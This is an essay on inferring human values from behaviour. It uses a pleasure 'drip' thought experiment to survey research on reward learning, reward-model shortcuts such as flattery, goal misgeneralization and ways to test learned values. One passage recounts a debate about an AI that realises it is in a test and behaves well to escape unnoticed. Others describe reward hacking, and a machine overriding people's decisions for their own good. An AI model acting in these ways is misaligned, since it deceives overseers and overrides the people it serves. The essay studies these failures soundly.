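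People are also still learning what they like, whereas standard methods assume that they already choose nearly as well as they can. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone improve with practice. They prove that some methods work under particular assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. This matters because early and late choices can point to different rewards, as they did for the learner that chose differently about the drug after two forced doses.

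### A love of reality or a bias against machines

Suppose someone offers people a real drip and most refuse. If people choose sensibly, their refusal counts heavily against A. But a defender can keep A by saying that people want only pleasure and have an irrational prejudice against machines.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why behaviour can't refute the claim that people secretly want pleasure above all. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more watching would add nothing.

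Even then, any reward function at all fits, provided that the observer picks the right planner to go with it. Leaving out the noise, here are five accounts of a person who turns down the drip at (10, 0) for dinner:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Pleasure and reality, *p* + 2*c* | Picks the highest score |
| Pleasure alone, *p* | Adds 2*c* out of prejudice, then picks the highest score |
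| Nothing | Does whatever they do, regardless of what they want |
| To do exactly what they do | Picks the highest score |
| To avoid pleasure and reality, −(*p* + 2*c*) | Always picks the lowest score |

All five accounts predict the same act here and in every other situation. The last one describes someone who hates their whole life and is completely incompetent at escaping it. This account is absurd, but nothing the person does will contradict it.

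Preferring the simplest account, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data, does not rule out the accounts on which the person wants nothing, or wants to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the account. Any account that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. These two accounts add only a line or two of code to that description, so they are about as short as an account can be.

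A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to separate out each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part informally and call it a conjecture.

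Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only two minus signs, so the account in which a person hates their life is about as simple as the one in which they love it. The same reasoning applies to "values reality" and "wants pleasure but is prejudiced against machines". Both contain the term 2*c*, which counts as a want in the first account and a mistake in the second, and moving it hardly changes the length of the program. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures of simplicity that include computing time, and find that these don't help either.

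The construction extends to people already on the drip. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that changes what a person pursues, for instance by injecting drugs or operating on the brain. Afterwards the person eagerly pursues the new goal. They may still be rational and really want this now, or they may want what they always wanted and have been overridden by the machine. Both accounts fit everything the person does before and after the change.

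A machine that assigned even a small probability to the first account might operate if the new desire was very easy to satisfy and satisfying it did little harm by the standards of the old one. A permanent drip meets the first condition but would usually fail the second. If people are bad at getting what they want, the machine has a further reason to intervene, because it can often serve their wants better by making their decisions for them.

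### Getting beyond behaviour

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they didn't get from watching behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a sensible want or a reasonable way to choose. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Others deal with how to extend a person's preferences to new and unexpected situations.

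Premise 3 is an assumption of that last kind. We have to assume it before we can infer anything about the drip from ordinary choices, though the defender presents it as something those choices have shown. The assumption may still be reasonable, as it was for the friends who bought nectarines for someone who loves peaches. The defender needs to give a reason for thinking that the drip is like the nectarine, and an opponent who denies this needs to give one too.

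Different value functions can also fit what people say. Knowing what a person would do in every situation includes knowing what they would say, and "I would hate that" can be modelled as the planner's output, like any other act. Treating a sincere statement as evidence of what someone wants is a normative assumption. Almost everyone makes it, and most people expect their friends to make it too.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help distinguish between two value functions that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, either because she wants his money and thinks her cards will win, or because she is in love with him, thinks from his manner that he has the better hand, and wants to flatter him by losing. If an observer could see that Alice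 had worked out the odds from the cards, that would suggest she wanted the money, whereas ignoring the cards and studying Bob's face would suggest love.

Brain research could conceivably do this for the drip by finding out whether people who refuse it are weighing expected pleasure or something else. The evidence on liking and wanting is a start. But the observer would need to know what each brain signal stands for, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this is itself a hard problem. They avoided it with Alice because they had labelled the variables themselves.

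*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) offers a more practical reply, which accepts the argument about behaviour and adds another kind of data. Researchers watch people do tasks where the goal is already known, and use those cases to learn how people's actions reflect what they want. Rawat and Rust mention professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win, so their choice of serve reveals what they believe about their chances. To apply this to the drip, researchers would need examples of people whose deepest wants were already known, but the two sides disagree about what those wants are.

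Even with these replies, "prejudice against machines" is a worse explanation than "values reality". If a refusal shows none of the usual signs of error, the only reason left to call it a mistake is that the theory requires it.

### Means mistaken for ends

A program can also go wrong by learning that people want something for its own sake when they value it only for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which has to guess whether to cook her more vegetables or look for a healthier ice cream.

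Marklund and colleagues show that this seemingly small error can be disastrous, using an environment with only three situations. In human terms, an ordinary day is worth 0, an exam day is worth −1 and a graduation day is worth a large number *M*. On each ordinary day, there is a small chance of getting to sit the exam. The day after the exam, the student can either graduate or sit it again. After graduating, she goes back to ordinary days.

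Suppose that *M* is 103 and the chance of an exam is 1 in 100. A full round takes 102 days on average and brings in 103 − 1 = 102, so the best plan is worth 1 a day. Suppose also that a machine learns every value correctly except that of an exam day, which it scores at *M*/20, or 5.15, because exams lead to graduation. By its figures, going round the cycle is worth about 1.06 a day and sitting the exam forever is worth 5.15 a day. So it keeps her in the exam hall, where she really gets −1 a day, the worst possible result.

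The error was only a twentieth of the value of graduating. An error of that size does this damage only if the daily chance of an exam is below 1 in 19, so graduation has to be fairly rare. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more general result about functions that mix true reward with anticipated reward. If anticipated reward has a weight of one-tenth, failure is certain whenever the daily chance is below 1 in 30 and *M* is above 900.

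Common methods naturally lead to this mistake. When people compare short stretches of behaviour, they look ahead and prefer the stretch that leaves them better placed, but the program is trained as if they judged each stretch only by what happens in it. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the stretches are single steps, the program learns the anticipated value of each situation and treats it as the reward. Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. A program trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

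Marklund and colleagues say that their theorems cover only the small environment, and that their exact definition of the error is probably too strict for real cases. They expect trouble wherever the best situations are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding situation is easy to stay in.

The drip fits that description if people value pleasure mainly as a sign that things are going well. Weddings and finished novels are rare, but the drip could make the pleasure that goes with them permanent. A person who cares only about *c* makes the same everyday choices as a pleasure-seeker, but values the drip at 0, less than an evening of television. A machine that had learned to score outcomes by pleasure would keep this person on the drip for ever, much as the program stayed on its ladder.

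The opposite mistake is also possible. Perhaps people want to know the truth only because, as Silverstein suggested, those who check the ice before walking on it tend to be happier. A machine that had learned function B would then be treating a means as an end. It would give a life at (1, 8), full of accurate and upsetting news, a score of 17 and prefer it to dinner, which scores 16. The person, who actually follows A, would get a pleasure of 1 instead of 6. If the work of Marklund and colleagues counts against the drip, it counts equally against a machine that forces reality on people for its own sake.

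Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a partial remedy: learn two functions from people's choices, one for what they get during a stretch of behaviour and one for how good a position they are in afterwards. With suitable comparisons, this could reveal that the woman dislikes vegetables but wants to be healthy. It wouldn't distinguish A from B using the original record, because pleasure and reality always occur together there.

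The numbers also don't show which mistake is worse. If the person really follows A, they lose 4 by being kept off the drip at (10, 0). If they really follow B, they lose 6 by being put on it, or 2 after dividing by 3 to put both functions on the same scale of noise. On that scale, wrongly withholding the drip looks like the bigger loss, though a unit may not mean the same for two different people. The better reason for caution is that a permanent drip can't be undone, whereas a machine that withholds the drip now can still offer it next year.

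## Testing a learned value function on situations not yet met

A machine that had learned function A from how someone spends their evenings would offer them the drip, while one that had learned function B would leave them at dinner with their friends. Engineers usually test what a program has learned by hiding part of the data, say one choice in five, and checking how well the program predicts the hidden choices. A and B make the same predictions about ordinary choices, so they would score the same no matter how many of those choices the engineers hid.

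The hidden choices come from the same life as the rest, so they test only whether a function can predict more of that life. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell a parable about a US army program that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The program did suspiciously well, and the researchers then noticed that the photographs of Soviet tanks all came from a sunny day and those of American tanks all came from a cloudy day. The program was sorting the pictures by brightness. Hiding some of the photographs from the program would not have exposed the mistake. Similarly, a program in the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's laboratory recognised insects on microscope slides by the size of the air bubbles, because the laboratory had made the slides for different insects on different days.

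Companies that build language models face this problem with reward models, programs that learn from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences among the answers it learned from and how well it predicts them among the answers a language model gives after being trained to score highly on it. The gap tends to open because this training searches for the highest-scoring answers, and some answers score highly only because of errors in the reward model. A machine that maximised function A would likewise search for the most pleasant option available, so it would choose the drip even though the drip appears nowhere in the record.

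Collecting more ordinary choices doesn't help either. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simple class of models in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They divide a model's error in new conditions into two parts. One shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The other comes from features that accompanied good answers during training but no longer do, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

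### Simulations and continued learning

In 2015 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, and Jacob Cannell, a programmer who was writing software to simulate neural networks, argued on a forum about whether practical testing could solve this problem. Cannell doubted that anyone could prove theorems about the behaviour of something as complex as a general AI, and wanted to rely on simulations. New designs would grow up in a virtual world with medieval knowledge, unaware that it was virtual, and people would join them to teach them values. Designers would then regrow the designs that behaved well in worlds closer to the modern one. The machines would also keep learning after their release, as people do. Cannell thought they needed to be better than humans but not perfect.

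Dai replied that a machine could do well in every simulation and still go wrong later, by becoming overconfident that some state of the world was highly desirable. It might also work out that it was in a test and behave well to get out. Cannell regarded the first problem as ordinary overfitting, which machine learning has always had to deal with. For the second to happen, he thought, the machine would have to understand the world well but human values badly, realise it was in a simulation, want to leave, and escape its operators' notice throughout, all at once.

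Dai also worried that if a machine thinks much faster than people, waiting for their answers would slow it down considerably, so its owners would be tempted to let it ask less often. Dai admitted to not knowing what their own values were in very strange future worlds. Cannell pointed out that our world would already seem strange to our recent ancestors, and that thought experiments and science fiction let people explore their values in advance.

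Dai had the stronger argument about the drip. A program overfits when it learns chance features of a small sample. More data of the same kind usually fixes that, but no amount of it can distinguish A from B. A simulated medieval village would help only if someone put a drip in it and already knew how the machine should respond. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) calls continued learning essential, and it does correct mistakes that leave evidence. But a machine that wrongly put someone on the drip would then observe that person clinging to it, and would treat this as evidence that it had acted correctly. Cannell's remark about thought experiments was more useful, since several of the methods below consist of inventing them.

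### Two ways to score a situation nobody has lived in

A test also needs a correct answer to compare the machine's answer with. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes two ways to get one. It treats a person's values as concepts that have become linked with reward and that the person may now care about for their own sake. In the first method, a machine would find out what a person finds rewarding and how they feel about various things, and rank outcomes accordingly. If the ranking of a new scenario was uncertain, the machine could estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it, and so how much they would come to value it. The second method is meant to stop such a machine from rewriting people's minds to give them more reward. The machine would have to check whether the rewriting was acceptable under the person's values, and could not go ahead if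 it wasn't.

The learner that preferred problems to an untried drug shows how much these rules can differ. Machine A, which predicts reward, will favour the drug by 10 to 6, while machine B, which consults the learner's present values, will favour problems by 6 to 0. Both machines have all the facts right, so no further observation of the learner can settle which is correct. The test result therefore depends on the scoring rule the tester chooses, since B is wrong about the drip if situations are scored by predicted reward, and A is wrong if they are scored by present approval.

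Sotala uses the first rule to rank outcomes and the second to check the machine's own actions. Such a machine might therefore rate the drip as the best outcome and yet not be allowed to bring it about. This combination is uneasy because Sotala would also let the machine nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, provided that their existing values endorse the nudge, and someone on the drip is very easy to satisfy. Sotala also grants that when people's intuitions conflict, the order in which they consider their dilemmas may affect what they conclude, so "present approval" may depend on who asks the questions and how.

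Neither rule is right in every case. If present approval decided the matter, the reluctant diner would never have tried sushi, and going by predicted reward, someone whose brain was being electrically stimulated should count floor tiles. Another of Sotala's examples suggests a third approach, which is to ask what an old value was for. Under American law, landowners once controlled everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court agreed. Sotala thinks the change seemed right because it took away little that landowners cared about and made air travel possible. A machine given only landowners' preferences, without the reasons for them, couldn't have reached this conclusion. Similarly, to infer from people's liking for pleasant evenings that they would want the drip, we need to know whether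 they want pleasure for itself or for what usually comes with it.

### Finding cases that separate the candidates

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers developed several ways to find situations in which two candidate value functions predict different behaviour. The first is to change a person's surroundings and watch what they do.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set aside the scale of the rewards, which is arbitrary and which no experiment can reveal. The remaining uncertainty comes only from the observer having seen too few environments, and an experimenter with complete control over them can remove it quickly. The experimenter first offers situations in pairs and keeps the winners until only the best is left, then finds the worst in the same way. The experimenter then offers each of the others as a certainty against a gamble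 between the best and the worst. If a person prefers dinner for certain to a gamble with even odds, dinner is worth more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The next gamble gives a 75% chance of the best, and each further choice halves the range in which the value can lie. Ten gambles narrow the value of dinner to within about a thousandth.

An experimenter with that much control could offer people the drip, so the result for an experimenter with limited control is more useful. Amin and Singh simulated an agent on a grid of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The experimenter could only put up walls to make mazes. One program chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two programs that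 picked mazes at random. No method that used a single maze got the error below 5. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), explicitly aimed to generalise to new tasks, which most earlier work had not attempted.

For people, the equivalent of a wall might be a cancelled train, a closed café, or anything else that forces a choice they don't normally face. But unlike people, the simulated agents always took the best route and their rewards never changed.

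*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method of inventing situations and asking people about them. It illustrates the idea with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a train run into several people or divert it onto a track where it will hit one. Suppose a machine has seen only cases where one track is empty, or where fewer people are on the train's current track than on the other. A person who counts lives and a person who refuses to cause a death would make the same decisions in all of these cases, so the machine can't tell which one it is learning from. It should ask about a case with more people on the current track and at least one on the other.

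Their program, ReQueST, first learns how its environment works, so that it can simulate sequences of events without causing them. It then trains several networks to predict the user's ratings and generates four kinds of hypothetical sequence: those on which the networks disagree most, those they predict the user will rate highest, those they predict the user will rate lowest, and those least like anything so far. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the networks learn from the labels, and the process repeats.

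In one task, an agent had to reach a goal without falling into a trap. During training it started so far from the trap that it hardly ever got there, but in the test it started close by. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, and its agent never fell in. Programs that could get feedback only on events that happened during training recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

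The hypotheticals that the networks predict the user will love are the most relevant to the drip. If all the networks had learned function A, they would give the drip similar scores, so a search for disagreement between them would miss it. A search for the highest predicted score would find it straight away, and the program would describe the drip to the user before building one.

However, all the users in these experiments were simulated and answered correctly according to a known reward. Reddy and colleagues found that the most informative hypotheticals can be too unrealistic for a user to judge. In a car-racing game, the program did best when it asked only about situations that could really happen, but in the trap task it also had to ask about ones that couldn't. Questions about the drip can also be too unrealistic to judge, as shown by the philosophers who couldn't keep to the rules of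 the experience machine.

### When a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers who proved that behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes, has since worked on what he calls concept extrapolation. Many concepts combine features that have always occurred together. Franklin and colleagues give the example of death, which doctors once defined as the heart stopping. A police robot with that definition would arrest heart surgeons for the "deaths" they cause during transplants. When the features no longer occur together, somebody has to decide which of them should define the concept.

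In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes a small model of wireheading in machines. A program gets its reward from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and later becomes able to change the writing. It should then detect that smiles and labels can differ, and produce one candidate reward for each. Armstrong also points out that the old concept of temperature split into two, the quantity in physics and the feeling of heat, and neither is a mistake. Pleasure may split similarly into the feeling and the sense that things are going well, in which case the drip would supply only the feeling.

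Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested the method in a video game where the player has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it, an ordinary program kept running to the right and often ignored the coin. It collected the coin in 59% of levels, hardly better than the 56% achieved by a program that moved right at random. Their own program was given the new levels without any reward and generated two candidate goals, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand side". It showed a person one picture for each. After the person picked the coin, the program succeeded in 72% of levels. A "prudent" version, which maximised the average of the two candidates without human input, succeeded in 65%.

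Averaging works fairly well in the game because a player can fetch the coin and then run to the right. It is much less safe with the drip. If we divide B by 3 so that its noise is on the same scale as A's, the average of the two functions is 6.7 for the drip at (10, 0) and 5.7 for dinner at (6, 5), so the prudent machine chooses the drip. Without the division, the averages are 10 and 11, and it chooses dinner. Ordinary behaviour doesn't determine the scale, so the machine can't use it to decide which average is right. The machine can avoid this problem by asking the person.

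A little variety during training can also prevent the mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the program learned to go for the coin wherever it was. This gives some hope that mild cases can teach us about extreme ones, but the drip differs from an evening out much more than a coin in the middle of a level differs from one near the end.

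### What newer reward models get wrong

Most of this work used small games and simulated users. Reward models trained on human comparisons have since provided many real examples of failure. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) lists wordiness, an agreeable tone and flattery among the features that raise an answer's score without improving it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that a limited set of preferences isn't enough to distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

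*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a program can recover the factors people really care about, even without any measure of the misleading ones. But no such method could help with the record of dinners and television, because A and B fit it equally well.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose adding "ties" to the training data. These are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a misleading feature, with each answer labelled the winner half the time, so the model learns that the feature doesn't predict which answer is better. In *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues worked out which ties help most. They trained a small language model to recommend hotels whose merits were price, distance and star rating. Seven irrelevant details,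 such as the age of the building, correlated with those merits in the training data, but the correlation was reversed in the test. With 500 randomly chosen ties, the model picked the better hotel 75% of the time. With the 500 ties on which it had most strongly preferred one answer, it was right 92% of the time. Testers with a limited number of questions should therefore look for cases where a model strongly prefers one of two equally good answers.

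People who choose ties for training a model have to know which pairs really are equal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters will call two lives a tie if they feel the same from inside, and a machine trained on such ties will learn to ignore reality. Someone who accepts B will call the drip at (10, 0) a tie with a duller but real evening at (6, 2), since both score 10. A reply in the discussion under *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* concedes that ties can't take a model beyond the judgement of the people who picked them.

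### A comforting falsehood or an unwelcome truth

We can test A against B without a drip. Suppose a woman has written a novel that all her friends say is wonderful, and a publisher has sent her an honest report that she suspects is unfavourable. If she throws the envelope away, she keeps a comforting falsehood, at (7, 0). If she opens it, she gets an unwelcome truth, at (5, 4). Under A the falsehood scores 7 and the truth 5, so she keeps the falsehood with probability 0.88. Under B they score 7 and 13, and the probability is 0.12.

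Opening the envelope is 7.4 times as probable under B as under A (0.88 divided by 0.12, using unrounded values). An observer who began with even odds should now favour B by 7.4 to 1. If she opened a second envelope, the odds would rise to about 55 to 1, so two evenings like this would provide more evidence than a million ordinary ones. If she threw the second envelope away, the odds would return to even.

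This calculation assumes that the observer knows how pleasant and how truthful she finds each option, that she is as consistent in unusual choices as in ordinary ones, and that the two choices are independent. It also assumes that she doesn't want the report for another purpose, such as revising the book so that it sells. A defender of A can still attribute her choice to a prejudice in favour of bad news.

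The observer has also considered only two functions, A and B. A gives contact with reality no weight and B gives it a weight of 2, but someone might give it 0.6. The table adds this person's function and function C. All four functions fit the ordinary record equally well.

| Probability of choosing | Truth (5, 4) over falsehood (7, 0) | Dinner (6, 5) over the drip (10, 0) | Dinner over a stronger drip (100, 0) |
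|---|---|---|---|
| A: *p* | 0.12 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| *p* + 0.6*c* | 0.56 | 0.35 | almost 0 |
| B: *p* + 2*c* | 0.88 | 0.88 | almost 0 |
| C: B with pleasure capped at 10 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Anyone whose weight is between 0.5 and 0.8, such as the person with a weight of 0.6, usually opens the envelope but would also usually take the drip, so preferring the truth in one mild case doesn't guarantee refusing the drip. B and C make the same prediction about the envelope, so we can't learn from envelope choices, however many we observe, whether someone would give up everything for a strong enough pleasure.

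### Answers and actions

Asking the woman about the envelope is much easier than arranging for her to receive one, and ReQueST and Armstrong's program both use this approach. But her answer would be a stated preference, which is suspect under premise 2. A defender of the drip can accept every calculation above and reply that people will naturally *say* they prefer the truth.

How much this matters depends on how the answers go wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that she always gives the respectable answer, whatever she would really do. If she says she would open the envelope, the odds for B rise only to about 1.7 to 1, whereas actually opening it would have raised them to 7.4 to 1. Asking her again hardly helps, because she may simply be giving the respectable answer each time, and the odds can never go above 2 to 1 however many such answers she gives. If she says she would throw the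 envelope away, her answer is as strong evidence against B as actually throwing it away, since nobody says that to look respectable.

Choices aren't automatically better evidence. Sotala mentions a test in which children point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and get the one they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, and so get two, even though they understand the rule. An observer going by their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. Still, the best way to avoid circular reasoning is to find real choices in which comfort and truth conflict, and there are some in medicine.

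Huntington's disease is an incurable brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and kills about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of having inherited the gene, and since 1993 they have been able to find out for certain from a blood test. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined. Over about ten years, fewer than 10% took it to find out whether they would develop the disease.

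Among untested people whose examiners were at least 99% sure they already had the disease, the average estimate of their own chance of carrying the gene was 52%, and 11% put it at zero. They also acted on this optimism. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to have retired as people who knew they didn't. But those who were uncertain retired no earlier than people who knew they didn't carry it, even when their symptoms made the disease at least 90% likely.

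Oster and colleagues explain this with a model in which people partly choose their beliefs. Hope makes the waiting more pleasant but leads to worse plans. In a simplified version, suppose hope adds 5 points to the well-being of a woman who carries the gene, and planning as if she were healthy takes away 6, so she is 1 point worse off without the test. If she doesn't carry the gene, the test changes nothing. Suppose also that the nuisance of testing takes away 0.7 points. At a 50% risk of carrying the gene, the test's average benefit before the nuisance is 0.5 points, so she avoids it. At 90% it is 0.9, so she takes it. This matches another of their findings, that people became more likely to take the test as their symptoms grew.

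A large group of people here choose a comforting belief over the truth about their own lives, despite real harm to themselves and on a matter of the greatest importance to them. Their choice is some of the best evidence for the defender in this dispute. Some of their optimism may have a medical cause, since the disease may affect people's awareness of their own symptoms, the subject of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. Hypothetical questions would have hidden much of this behaviour, because people are considerably more likely to say they would take a genetic test than to take one. Their answers about testing lean towards what sounds respectable, and their refusal of the drip may too.

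But refusing the test doesn't show that people follow A. If hope is worth (6, 3) to someone and certain knowledge of the disease (1, 5), then hope scores higher under both functions, by 6 to 1 under A and 12 to 11 under B. A person can care a great deal about the truth and still find this truth too painful. People who avoid the test also keep their families, their work and nearly all their true beliefs, which the drip would make worthless or take away.

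Other tests are more popular. Oster and colleagues cite studies in which around 60% of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer, and 40% of those with a family history of colon cancer, took a genetic test. Only 25% of those contacted about a test for Alzheimer's disease were interested. People seem more willing to learn bad news when they can do something about it. This is weak evidence that people value truth for its own sake, since someone who cared only about pleasure would also want to catch cancer early.

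The most interesting cases are people who take a test when it can no longer tell them much. Oster and colleagues estimate that as many as half of those at risk of Huntington's disease get tested to confirm what their symptoms have shown. By then the result has little practical use and ends any remaining hope. Some may need it for an insurer or an employer, but others may just want to know.

### How to test for the drip

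A good test would begin with graded cases. A person who gives reality a weight of *w* switches from the truth at (5, 4) to the falsehood once the falsehood's pleasure rises above 5 + 4*w*. That threshold is 5 under A, 7.4 for the person with a weight of 0.6, and 13 under B. No ordinary option provides more than 13 units of pleasure, so the switch would never appear under B. If less truth is at stake, say (5, 1), someone who follows B switches at 7, which researchers can observe. They should therefore vary both how much reality a person stands to lose and how much pleasure they stand to gain, and use real choices wherever they can. If people give up less truth for each extra unit of pleasure than for the one before, that would be a sign of something like C.

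People could then try mild versions of the drip for a fixed time, such as an evening on a safe and pleasant drug and later a weekend. Researchers would ask them before the trial, during it, and some weeks after the effects had worn off whether they would accept a longer stay. If someone refuses both before the trial and after recovering from it, the refusal is not due to ignorance of the experience. Acceptance at both times would likewise not be due to the drug's influence.

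When the two answers differ, the trial itself may have changed what the person wants, as it changed the learner that came to prefer the drug. To show how often this happens, a comparison group could get the same drug while doing something pointless, such as counting floor tiles. If many of them came to believe they had always wanted to count tiles, enthusiasm for the drip after a trial would be poor evidence of a hidden wish for it. The evidence would be stronger if hardly any did. The participants could also say in advance which of their answers they would want others to follow.

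A machine that had to act before the results were in could go ahead wherever its candidate functions agreed. Going to dinner scores higher than staying in front of the television under both A and B, so the machine needn't ask about that. Where the functions disagree, it should ask the person, wait for the answer, and do nothing irreversible in the meantime. Dai's worry about the drawbacks of asking is less serious here, because decisions as large as the drip are rare and a delay of a few days does little harm.

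This arrangement favours present approval over predicted reward, and a defender of the drip can fairly object to that. But the machine would not treat a refusal as proof of what the person wants, and it could ask again next year. A more practical weakness is that the machine will detect a disagreement only if both functions are on its list. Ten networks that have all learned A will value the drip the same way, so the designers would have to add B and C by hand. Even then, B and C will still give different values for the drip at (100, 0) after every graded case and every trial, so the machine will have to keep asking.
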